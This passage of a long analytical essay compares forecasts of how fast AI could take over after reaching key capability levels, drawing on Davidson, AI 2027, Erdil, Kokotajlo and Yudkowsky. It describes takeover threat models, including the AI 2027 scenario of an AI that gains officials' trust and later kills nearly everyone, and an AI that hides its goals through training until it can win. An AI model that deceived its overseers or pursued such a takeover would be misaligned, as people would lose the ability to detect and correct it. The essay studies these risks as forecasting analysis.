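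Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. People might get little warning from their wages. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first, because the tasks left to people become more valuable, and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything.

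*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual takeover scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stopped halfway, people might still do enough of the work to remain necessary. Unlike for a takeover in days, an explanation is also needed for why people would carry on for years despite seeing problems. Competition is a plausible one, but governments have sometimes restricted profitable technologies, and nobody knows how strong the pressure to adopt AI would be once the harm was obvious.

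### Why adoption might take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades. Their 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes between inventing a technology, making useful products with it, and spreading those products through society. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with a new language model. Training the model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion.

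An AI company can develop capable systems faster without speeding up the changes that other organisations must make to use them well. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work around electric motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, summarises their argument as a prediction that controlling AI will make up more and more of people's work. They and Kulveit's group therefore draw opposite conclusions from gradual change. Slow adoption could give people time to learn how to supervise AI, but they could also forget how to manage without it. Which happens depends largely on whether employers keep paying for supervision after it becomes the slowest part of the work.

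Economists call the slowest parts of a process its weak links. Suppose a lawyer spends four hours on research and four hours talking to clients per case. If AI cuts the research time to nothing, the lawyer can complete two cases in an eight-hour day instead of one. A better research tool couldn't raise that to three, because each case would still take four hours of talking to clients.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to the whole economy. In its simplest form, their formula for total output *Y* is

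Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of each task and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, in this case between tasks. They assume that σ is below 1, so every task is essential. With two tasks and a σ of 0.5, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

If two tasks each produce 2 units, total output is 1. If AI makes the output of the first task infinite, the total rises to 2 and stays there until the second task improves. By the same arithmetic, if software made up 2% of a country's economy, an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

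Jones and Tonetti fitted a fuller model to American data and used it to project economic growth. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060.

These dates depend on rough measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks employers had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". The larger uncertainty is whether past automation is a good guide to future automation. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) objects that even Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching only 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because automation may come much earlier than Jones allows for.

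Weak links, the tasks AI cannot yet do, delay explosive growth but don't rule it out. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered the argument that gradual automation would spread AI's impact over too many years for growth to explode. They thought this argument holds only if AI that can do everything needs vastly more computing power and data than AI that first speeds up the economy. Otherwise, AI would automate the remaining tasks fairly soon, removing the last bottlenecks. An economy could therefore change modestly for a long time and then very quickly.

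Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a long wait mainly because he doubts AI can speed up its own progress without more chips. He debated Kokotajlo in November 2026 in the episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil said their main disagreement was about how likely a software intelligence explosion is to continue through many tenfold gains before it fades. He gave this a 10–20% chance within three years, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify more. Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

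Erdil expects AI to keep improving at a pace set largely by how fast companies can add chips and data, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo answered that AI will probably automate AI research first, perhaps in 2027, and that the resulting progress will quickly remove other weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do to learn. They therefore disagree mostly about *r*, the returns to research effort, and much less about how slowly offices and factories adopt new tools. Erdil is right to be cautious about the evidence, but the same evidence can't justify confidence that an explosion won't happen.

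### Faster coding inside and outside AI companies

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they hold different views of how technology has changed history, and only partly because of technical facts. That may be true of forecasts for 2075, but researchers can now measure some early effects of adoption.

Programmers took up AI early, so software is a good place to look for its effects. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so people were not using much more software.

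A weak-links calculation gives a similar result. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work needed for a release, and the rest, such as deciding what to build and testing it with customers, takes as long as ever. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180%, then releases become

1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

times as frequent. Even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, and some programmers may have used the extra code to make each release better, which a count would miss. Still, the study is good evidence that a large gain in one task can become a small gain in finished products.

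AI companies have gone further in automating their own coding. Even at Anthropic, an eightfold rise in daily code came with only about a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so the company clearly has bottlenecks too. But some of the people adopting the tools there also build them. They can change how they work without a customer's approval, and a computer can check many of their results.

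An AI company that doubles its pace also gets better tools for its own research, whereas an ordinary software company that releases 30% more products gives its customers a few more apps.

Patel, who hosted the debate, accepts that AI is much less useful in ordinary jobs than its test scores suggest. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day reports seeing nothing like the change Patel describes. Patel agrees that today's models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, which limits their productivity, but still expects superintelligence by 2030. These beliefs are compatible because AI could become very good at AI research before it becomes a dependable office worker.

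### Slow adoption and early loss of control

80,000 Hours divides forecasters into two camps. One expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, and the other expects intelligence, technology and industry to accelerate together over 5 to 20 years. The slower camp, whose members are often economists, worries mainly about gradual disempowerment. But both processes could happen at once. Millions of AI systems might be doing research to improve their successors in a data centre while shops, schools and hospitals ran much as they do today.

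Christiano himself has moved towards the faster view. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he predicts much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. Slow adoption elsewhere would give little protection against the systems this research produced.

The economists' measure of importance is also a poor way to judge which tasks matter for a takeover. A task's share of national output indicates how much richer a country would be with more of it, but hacking accounts for hardly any output and could still shut down a bank or a power grid. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of the dangers forward. People have to improve nearly every link in a chain to gain the full benefit of AI, but an attacker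 only has to break one. An AI seeking control therefore wouldn't have to wait until machines could do every job.

Some weak links can also disappear because people decide to do without them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human checking as the bottleneck in an economy full of AI workers. Suppose AI produces a design in one hour and an engineer takes eight hours to check it. If the company skips the check, it gets the design in one hour instead of nine, without any improvement in the AI. The harm from unchecked work might appear much later or fall on somebody else. Narayanan and Kapoor's future, in which people mostly supervise AI, depends on companies and governments resisting the temptation to skip these checks.

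Even if adoption takes decades, people may lose the ability to reverse it much earlier. Suppose a tax office automates its work but keeps 1,000 employees who know how to do it without AI, and would need 400 of them to run the office by hand. If 15% of those remaining leave each year and nobody replaces them, the number falls below 400 in the sixth year. Taxes still arrive as usual at that point, and the office may be working better than ever. It could train new people, but that would take time and money, and AI would still be running everything in the meantime.

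One office could recover with help from others. If power companies, hospitals, banks and armies had all done the same, there might be nobody to borrow staff from, and every year of retraining would put them further behind competitors that kept using AI. The point of no return would then come when no government was willing to accept the losses from going back. That could happen years before an AI refused an order.

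Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's influence by measuring its share of output, how many major company decisions it makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would help, but no one knows what level would be too high. Some important effects may also be ones nobody thought to measure. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen.

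In November 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But a gradual takeover would consist of particular steps, such as using AI to run a tax office more cheaply or diagnose patients faster, and these are harder to refuse than a general handover.

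## Published estimates on a common scale

Forecasters who expect a gradual handover and those who expect an intelligence explosion inside a data centre both give their forecasts in months or years, but they rarely time the same thing. A few have published an interval with a named start and end, while many more have published only a date.

### Davidson's distance and speed

A 2023 report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gives one of the most detailed intervals. The interval starts when AI could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that employers would profit from automating the tasks and could finish doing so within a year, whether or not they have. Davidson thinks AI at the end of this interval could very likely disempower humanity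 permanently if it wanted to, but any takeover may come much later.

The calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" developers need to train the stronger AI than the weaker one. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the quality of the software, so a company can double it by using twice as much computing power or finding a training method that needs half as much. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten. The evidence, from biology and existing AI systems, was weak, and Davidson considered anything from one to eight factors of ten plausible.

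The speed is how quickly effective compute grows in the largest training run. If AI gave no help with research, Davidson expected growth of about half a factor of ten a year, which is a little over threefold. The interval would then be

4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years

A fuller model of research and investment, with more bottlenecks, raised this to 12 years. Letting AI do a growing share of the research cut it to five years. Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs and got a median of about three years. This was lower partly because some of those inputs made powerful AI easy to train, which rules out a very large gap. A tenth of the runs gave less than 10 months, and a tenth gave more than 12 years.

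Davidson's own forecast allows for things the model leaves out. It has the same median but a wider spread, with a 20% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. If AI improves without sudden jumps, he thought there was about a 15% chance of less than one year and a 60% chance of less than five.

The report gives much less attention to what happens after AI matches human professionals at everything. Davidson's best guess is that AI would then far surpass them in less than a year. AI could raise research effort more than tenfold, at a time when software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year. In Planned Obsolescence, Davidson also estimated that it would take less than a year to go from AI as good as human experts at AI research to AI that could easily overthrow humanity. His main reason was the size of the AI workforce that a company could run at once,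 so the estimate depends on the assumption that experiments and new ideas could keep up.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divided the timeline behind the scenario *AI 2027* into three stages, starting in March 2027 with a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. They guessed how long each stage would take human researchers without AI's help, and how many times faster the work would go with it. They assumed no growth in the computing power used for training.

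| Stage ends with | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI | Median forecast | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The forecast's first stage requires four years of human research, which would take nearly ten months at five times human speed and about two months at 25 times. Because the speed rises during the stage, the simulation gives about four months. In total, the forecast fits 118 years of human research into 13 months.

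The medians are very uncertain. For the last stage alone, the 80% interval for the time people would need is 2.4 years to a million years. Superintelligence might arrive as early as June 2027, three months after the superhuman coder, or sometime after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that they relied heavily on intuition, so their median of about a year is better read as an informed opinion than as a measurement.

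In the scenario, December 2027 is also probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their future. The AI doesn't attack then, because people could still switch it off. It becomes a trusted adviser to American officials and persuades the military to automate faster. The United States and China build special zones for robot factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The AI waits until mid-2030 to kill nearly everybody with biological weapons. The superhuman coder therefore arrives nine months before the point of no return and more than three years before open takeover.

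According to *AI 2027*, AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than in its scenario, so a year of the scenario's progress might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events would probably move more slowly.

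The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave slower results. In the old forecast, each doubling of AI's speed-up took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if AI improves only in "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

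With Lifland's inputs, the new model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

### Personal estimates and surveys

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives one of the few estimates that end at the point of no return, which he defines as the point after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this point comes less than three years after AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 50% chance that it comes less than ten years after, and a 75% chance that it comes less than fifty years after.

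Alexander describes these figures as a rough attempt to combine several other guesses. He expects AI to take about four years from that starting point to outperform the top human geniuses in most fields. He expects it to take about ten years to actually do half of all knowledge-work jobs, since personal computers took about twenty years to spread through offices and AI has spread faster so far. An extremely persuasive AI might be able to take over before reaching either milestone.

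Surveys mostly ask when AI will reach some level of ability, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median date for machines that can beat people at any task without human help was 2047, but their median date for machines that could take over every occupation was 2116. A machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every occupation, so the 69-year difference comes more from the wording of the questions than from expectations about AI. The answers also changed when respondents gave the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year instead of the year that matched a given chance. At the end of 2025, combined forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

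In 2022, AI Impacts asked AI researchers to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate how likely machines were to then become "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. This is much slower than Davidson's forecast of less than a year. But the researchers answered before ChatGPT came out, and most AI experts seem to have thought little about such forecasts.

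### The intervals side by side

The table collects estimates that have both a start and an end, including two from earlier sections.

| Author and date | Start | End | Interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | Median 3 years; 10% chance of over 20 | Model and judgement |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI matches experts at AI research | AI could easily overthrow humanity | Under 1 year | Judgement, informed by the model |
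| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year; range 3 months to over 70 years | Model with many guessed inputs |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Point of no return | 9 months | Scenario |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Open takeover | Over 3 years | Scenario |
| Lifland, 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance of under 1 year; 60% of under 3 | Model and judgement |
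| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI does all AI research | Software 512 times as good | 17 months | Model |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Point of no return | Median 10 years; 25% chance of over 50 | Judgement |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Machines beat people at every task | Machines vastly better at all professions | 10% chance within 2 years; 60% within 30 | Survey |
| *Contra EY*, 2022 | A very capable AI exists | AI can rely on robots for its supplies | At least 30 years | Industrial history |

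Some numbers in the table agree only by coincidence. Lifland gives a 60% probability of under three years, which resembles Davidson's median of three years, but Davidson's interval ends at about human level and Lifland's extends to superintelligence.

Some of the differences between estimates disappear when they are measured from the same starting point. If we count from when AI can do AI research as well as the best people, the *Takeoff Forecast* medians imply about nine months until superintelligence, which fits Davidson's estimate of less than a year.

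Alexander's median is still ten times as long as Davidson's upper limit. This gap reflects a real disagreement, because AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs should be roughly as capable as AI that matches expert researchers, and both intervals end when people could no longer stop the AI. Davidson thinks faster research would be enough to produce an AI that could overthrow humanity, while Alexander thinks AI would probably also have to spread widely through the economy.

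### Dates counted from today

The forecasts that drew most attention in November 2026 were about when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They followed METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

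Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz also quotes Lifland's worry that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. A few days later, in Patel's interview, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, again if nobody slows down.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Time from November 2026 |
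|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | Humanity no longer in control | A worry, with no probability | 3–12 months |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 | Within 12 months |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | Within 14 months |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% for 2027 | Within 14 months |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Within 14 months |
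| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Within about 2 years |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Within about 2 years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | Expected by 2030 | 3–4 years |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | 13–14 years |

Patel's prediction comes from an essay quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. These forecasters are unusual even among people who worry about AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most of the AI safety community still expects the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months.

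None of the times in this second table is measured from the arrival of the first system, so they include any wait for it. If the first system didn't yet exist in November 2026, Christiano's forecast implies an interval of under a year in the third of futures he describes. It implies nothing about the interval in the other two-thirds, where the first system might arrive later.

An AI that could overthrow the government would not necessarily do so. According to Mowshowitz's notes, Christiano puts the risk of losing control over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. Erdil's date of 2040 for full automation also can't be used to infer how long a takeover would last. Even if he is right, a takeover could follow within a month of full automation.

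The gap between a forecaster's median dates for two events can differ from the time the forecaster expects between them. In an interview with Patel, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to automate all of AI research around 2030 or 2031 and to beat every human at their job around 2033. Those dates are two or three years apart, but Greenblatt said the second step would probably take less than a year once the first had happened.

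The gap between the median dates of two events can differ from the median interval between them. Suppose three futures are equally likely. In the first, AI automates research at the start of 2029 and beats everybody six months later. In the second, it automates research in 2031 and beats everybody in 2033. In the third, it automates research at the start of 2040 and beats everybody six months later. The median dates are 2031 and 2033, two years apart, but the median interval is six months.

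An earlier arrival may still be some evidence for a shorter interval. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, doublings shorten at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* forecast in 17% of all simulations. Among simulations where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the share is about 35%. Davidson's model has a similar pattern, because AI that is easy to develop arrives sooner and leaves a smaller gap to cross. Kokotajlo isn't sure the pattern is real, because companies will have far more chips if the first system comes late, which could make the takeoff very fast.

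### How earlier forecasts have fared

No forecast of an interval has come due yet, so only the forecast dates and the speeds leading up to the interval can be compared with events. The dates have changed a great deal. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the years by which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
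|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 by December | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

When the scenario came out, 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI, and both men's medians were later. Several newspapers nevertheless treated the last change as a retreat from a confident prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

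*AI 2027*'s forecast of how much AI would speed up research, the measure most relevant to takeoff, looked too high and then too low. In an early review of the scenario, quoted on the blog Second Thoughts, its authors put overall progress at 65% of the predicted pace, but AI's help with research at only 17% of the prediction. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Even under their most aggressive model, updated less than three months before, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

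Davidson's original date for AGI also looks too late. His model predicted 2040 with its original settings, but with newer data on chips and algorithms it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model also implies a faster takeoff if AGI is easier to build, so takeoff should last less than three years.

Some errors have been in the other direction. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave only about a 6% chance. With a few weeks of 2026 left, Anthropic's models still needed people for the most important work in model training, so the sceptical forecast will probably prove right.

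The people who study these questions most closely have both overestimated and underestimated the speed of AI progress within about a year. Their estimates of how long takeoff will last deserve more doubt than their arrival dates, because nobody has yet observed what happens after AI takes over AI research. Kokotajlo says he trusts the 2025 model less on takeoff than on arrival dates.

### Why the estimates differ

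Even a single forecaster's estimate changes with the starting point. Davidson's median is three years if he counts tasks across the whole economy, but five if he counts only AI research tasks. He expects AI to learn research tasks earlier, so by the time it can do 20% of the economy's work, part of the research takeoff will have already happened.

The choice of end point can matter even more. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. He guessed that employers would need about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%, assuming the AI stayed under human control. An AI trying to take over might not wait for employers to adopt it.

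Forecasts that end with superintelligence require few or no new factories because their endpoint is a level of ability. In *AI 2027*, most of the two and a half years between superintelligence and the open attack go into building robots, weapons and more factories. *Contra EY* gives at least thirty years because its estimate runs until an AI could do without human workers.

Forecasters also make different assumptions about how people will react. The estimates from Christiano and from Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and Davidson assumes the same about the year between human-level AI and superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a committee of officials and company managers sees evidence that its best AI is working against it, then votes 6–4 to keep using it. The scenario also has an alternative ending in which the committee slows down and people stay in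 control.

Alexander's longer estimate leaves governments more time to intervene. He thinks that if AI takes more than ten years to spread through offices, regulation will almost certainly be the reason. He also gives a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, an AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as the September 11 attacks or the start of the COVID pandemic did.

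## Why a claim of a short window needs a stated estimate

Many arguments about AI risk rely on a takeover being short without saying how short. The claim that "there will be no time to correct mistakes", for example, depends on how long the AI needs compared with how long people need. A six-month takeover would be too fast for a parliament that takes a year to pass a law, but not for engineers who can cut off a data centre's electricity in an afternoon.

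| Conclusion | Hidden comparison |
|---|---|
| There will be no time to correct mistakes | The takeover takes less time than people need to notice a mistake and correct it |
| The first system wins outright | The takeover takes less time than the nearest rival needs to catch up |
| Safeguards must be complete beforehand | The takeover takes less time than people need to build the missing safeguards |

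Nobody can judge these comparisons without a number on each side. For mistakes, it also matters when people first see that something is wrong. They will be too late if

time until the first sign + time to correct > time until the point of no return

Suppose the point of no return comes after 12 months and a correction takes five. If the first sign appears after two months, people finish the correction in month seven. If it appears after nine months, they finish in month 14, two months too late.

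Comparing the takeover time with the lead is only a first test of whether one system would win outright. A leader that finishes before its rival catches up might still lose to a government that has no comparable AI but controls the electricity. The leader might also win despite taking longer, if the rival arrives too weak to interfere.

Whether the window is too short to add a safeguard depends on the safeguard. Operators might disconnect a data centre within hours if they had already agreed on a plan. A company might need months to repair its security, and governments usually need years to negotiate a treaty. If a takeover takes one year, the treaty has to exist before it starts, but the company could still repair its security during that year, provided the AI didn't interfere.

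### The missing number in "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) publishes on its website, gives numbers for some of these quantities but not for how long an AI would need to take over. Yudkowsky expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can, and speaks of a rival doing so six months after the leader. He thinks people could work out how to make AI safe in about a hundred years if they could retry after every failure. The closest he comes to a takeover time is his image of everybody falling dead "within the same second", which describes only the final attack.

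*Contra EY* pointed out in 2022 that Yudkowsky's essay implies a rapid takeover without giving an explicit timeline. Yudkowsky makes a modest claim about speed, that events don't naturally happen on a timescale that makes it easy for people to react. This is true, and it is a good reason not to assume there will be enough time, but it doesn't show that there won't be.

The missing number matters most for his argument about the "first critical try", by which he means the first time anyone runs an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence. If its goals are wrong, he argues, it kills everyone and nobody gets a second attempt. But if the AI needed five years to do this, its operators would have that long to discover the problem, switch it off and try again. The first attempt is critical only if the AI can take over faster than its operators can correct it, or if it can hide.

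Yudkowsky also expects many safety problems to appear together, late in AI's development. He compares this to human history, in which farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and contraception and other modern technology came later still. If the problems appear only in the last fifth of an AI takeoff, people would have two years to deal with them if the takeoff lasts ten years, but only six days if it lasts a month. Without an estimate of the takeoff's total length, nobody can use the comparison to judge how urgent the work would be.

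In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed that people have to get the first critical try right, but not that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. He also argued that an AI able to double the pace of AI research could greatly speed up safety research. Faster AI would therefore shorten both the time available to make AI safe and the time needed to do it.

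Whether faster research helps can depend on how quickly officials act. Suppose a takeover would take 36 months and a correction would take 24, made up of 18 months of research and six months of persuading officials to act. The correction would be finished a year early. If AI made both the takeover and the research ten times as fast, the takeover would take 3.6 months. The research would take only 1.8 months, but persuading officials would still take six, so the correction would take 7.8 months and be finished about four months late. If the officials also became ten times as fast, the correction would take 2.4 months and would again be in time.

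Part of Yudkowsky's case doesn't depend on a short takeover. If making AI safe takes many decades, people have to do most of the work beforehand even if a takeover lasts ten years. This argument depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, so critics wouldn't answer it by showing that takeovers are slow.

### Grace's objection about the feedback loop

Katja Grace pointed out in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that feedback loops, such as AI building better AI, run at very different rates. Technology has long helped people improve technology, for example, without causing explosive progress within days. Anyone confident of disaster therefore needs evidence that this particular loop is fast.

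Grace also doubted the comparison with apes, partly because AI researchers may not make an equivalent discovery just as AI reaches human level.

The amount of thinking that AIs do matters as well as its quality. Grace suggested that AIs that together were only slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while AIs as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. People would gain a lot of experience in dealing with AI's attempts to seize power if it spent decades between those two levels, but almost none if it spent a few weeks there.

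In 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic's internal records and judged that AI was speeding up the company's research. Grace's objection now applies mainly to what happens once people are no longer needed, which depends on *r*, whose value is still uncertain. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* similarly argues that the case for rapid self-improvement relies on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Both objections are good reasons not to be confident in a fast takeover, but they aren't evidence for a slow one, because a poorly supported assumption may still be true.

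### One belief, opposite conclusions

The same belief about speed can support opposite conclusions. Suppose somebody gives a takeover an even chance of taking less than a year and a 90% chance of taking between 0.1 and 10 years. A log-normal distribution represents this uncertainty well because it makes "ten times shorter" and "ten times longer" equally likely, which makes sense when people's estimates differ by multiples.

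The chance that the takeover finishes before a response that takes *R* years is

P = Φ(ln R / 1.4)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a given point. The 1.4 measures how wide the uncertainty is. It is ln 10 divided by 1.645, because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its middle. For a response of six months, ln 0.5 is about −0.69, and dividing by 1.4 gives about −0.5. About 31% of the curve lies to the left of that point.

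The middle row of the table gives the results for this belief. The other rows keep the same relative uncertainty but change the median.

| Median takeover time | Response takes 1 month | Response takes 6 months | Response takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 69% | 96% |
| 1 year | 4% | 31% | 78% |
| 10 years | under 0.1% | 2% | 19% |

Someone who believes the window is one year could correctly tell an emergency team that it would probably have enough time and a legislature that it probably wouldn't. If two people with this belief each made one of these statements without giving numbers, they would seem to disagree about AI when they were only thinking of different responses.

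People who disagree about the length of the window can also agree about the danger. A person who expects a window of three months and a person who expects one of ten years disagree by a factor of 40. But if the first assumes a response would take one month and the second assumes three years, they give almost the same chance of being too late, 22% and 19%. Their reasons would be different, and they should want different things done about the danger.

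The same calculation also gives the chance that a leader finishes before its rival catches up. On the one-year belief, that chance is 31% with a six-month lead and 69% with a two-year lead. Those are the two intervals Yudkowsky mentioned, so even his own figures leave open whether the first system would finish alone. But his conclusion doesn't require a single winner, since he expects several superintelligences to cooperate and exclude people.

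People would also be unsure of the response time. If the response might easily take a quarter of the expected time or four times as long, the 31% becomes 34% and the 4% becomes 6%, assuming the two uncertainties are independent. These changes are small compared with the effect of choosing a different response.

### Predicting the winner of a chess game

A common reply is that you can predict how a contest will end without predicting each step. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the chess program Stockfish 17 as an example. An ordinary player can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win.

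Knowing who will win a contest isn't enough to predict how long it will last. A player who is sure of losing to Stockfish, for example, still doesn't know whether the game will take 20 moves or 60. The length hardly matters in chess, because the weaker player can't switch off the opponent partway through. People facing an AI might be able to switch it off, and whether they do depends partly on how long the contest lasts.

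The prediction also depends on the starting position. A strong chess program that begins without its queen can lose to an ordinary player. At the start of a takeover, people would own the power stations, the factories and nearly all the weapons. Timothy B. Lee adds in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI, 2024) that a person with their own strong chess program would have a much fairer game. That helps only if the person's program is trustworthy and available in time.

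The chess comparison supports the claim that a superintelligence would probably win a contest that people let it finish. To conclude that people couldn't stop it, one also needs an estimate of how long the superintelligence would take to overcome their early advantages.

### An AI that hides until it is ready

Yudkowsky's stronger reply is that an AI with bad goals would hide them until it was nearly certain to win. People might then see only the last day of a takeover that had taken years.

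Under the one-year belief, a six-month response would be too late with a probability of 31% if people noticed the takeover at the start, and 87% if the first sign appeared when it was nine-tenths complete. With that late a sign, even a one-month response would be too late 45% of the time. Someone who expected a ten-year takeover with the same share hidden would face about the same odds as someone who expected a one-year takeover that was visible from the start.

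The claim that "there will be no time to correct mistakes" can therefore be true of a slow takeover. In that case, it is a claim about detection, and it needs an estimate of how likely people are to discover the plan each month.

Christiano doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and this training would weed out systems that held back. This argument is persuasive about hidden abilities, but much less so about hidden goals. An AI could pass every stage of training by doing excellent work, without revealing what it meant to do later.

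### Preparing for the shortest case

People who can't rule out a short takeover may still want to concentrate on preparing for one, since it would leave them no time to make new plans. Christiano similarly wrote in 2022 that if the problem is severe and emerges quickly, it would be better to have a clearer plan well in advance.

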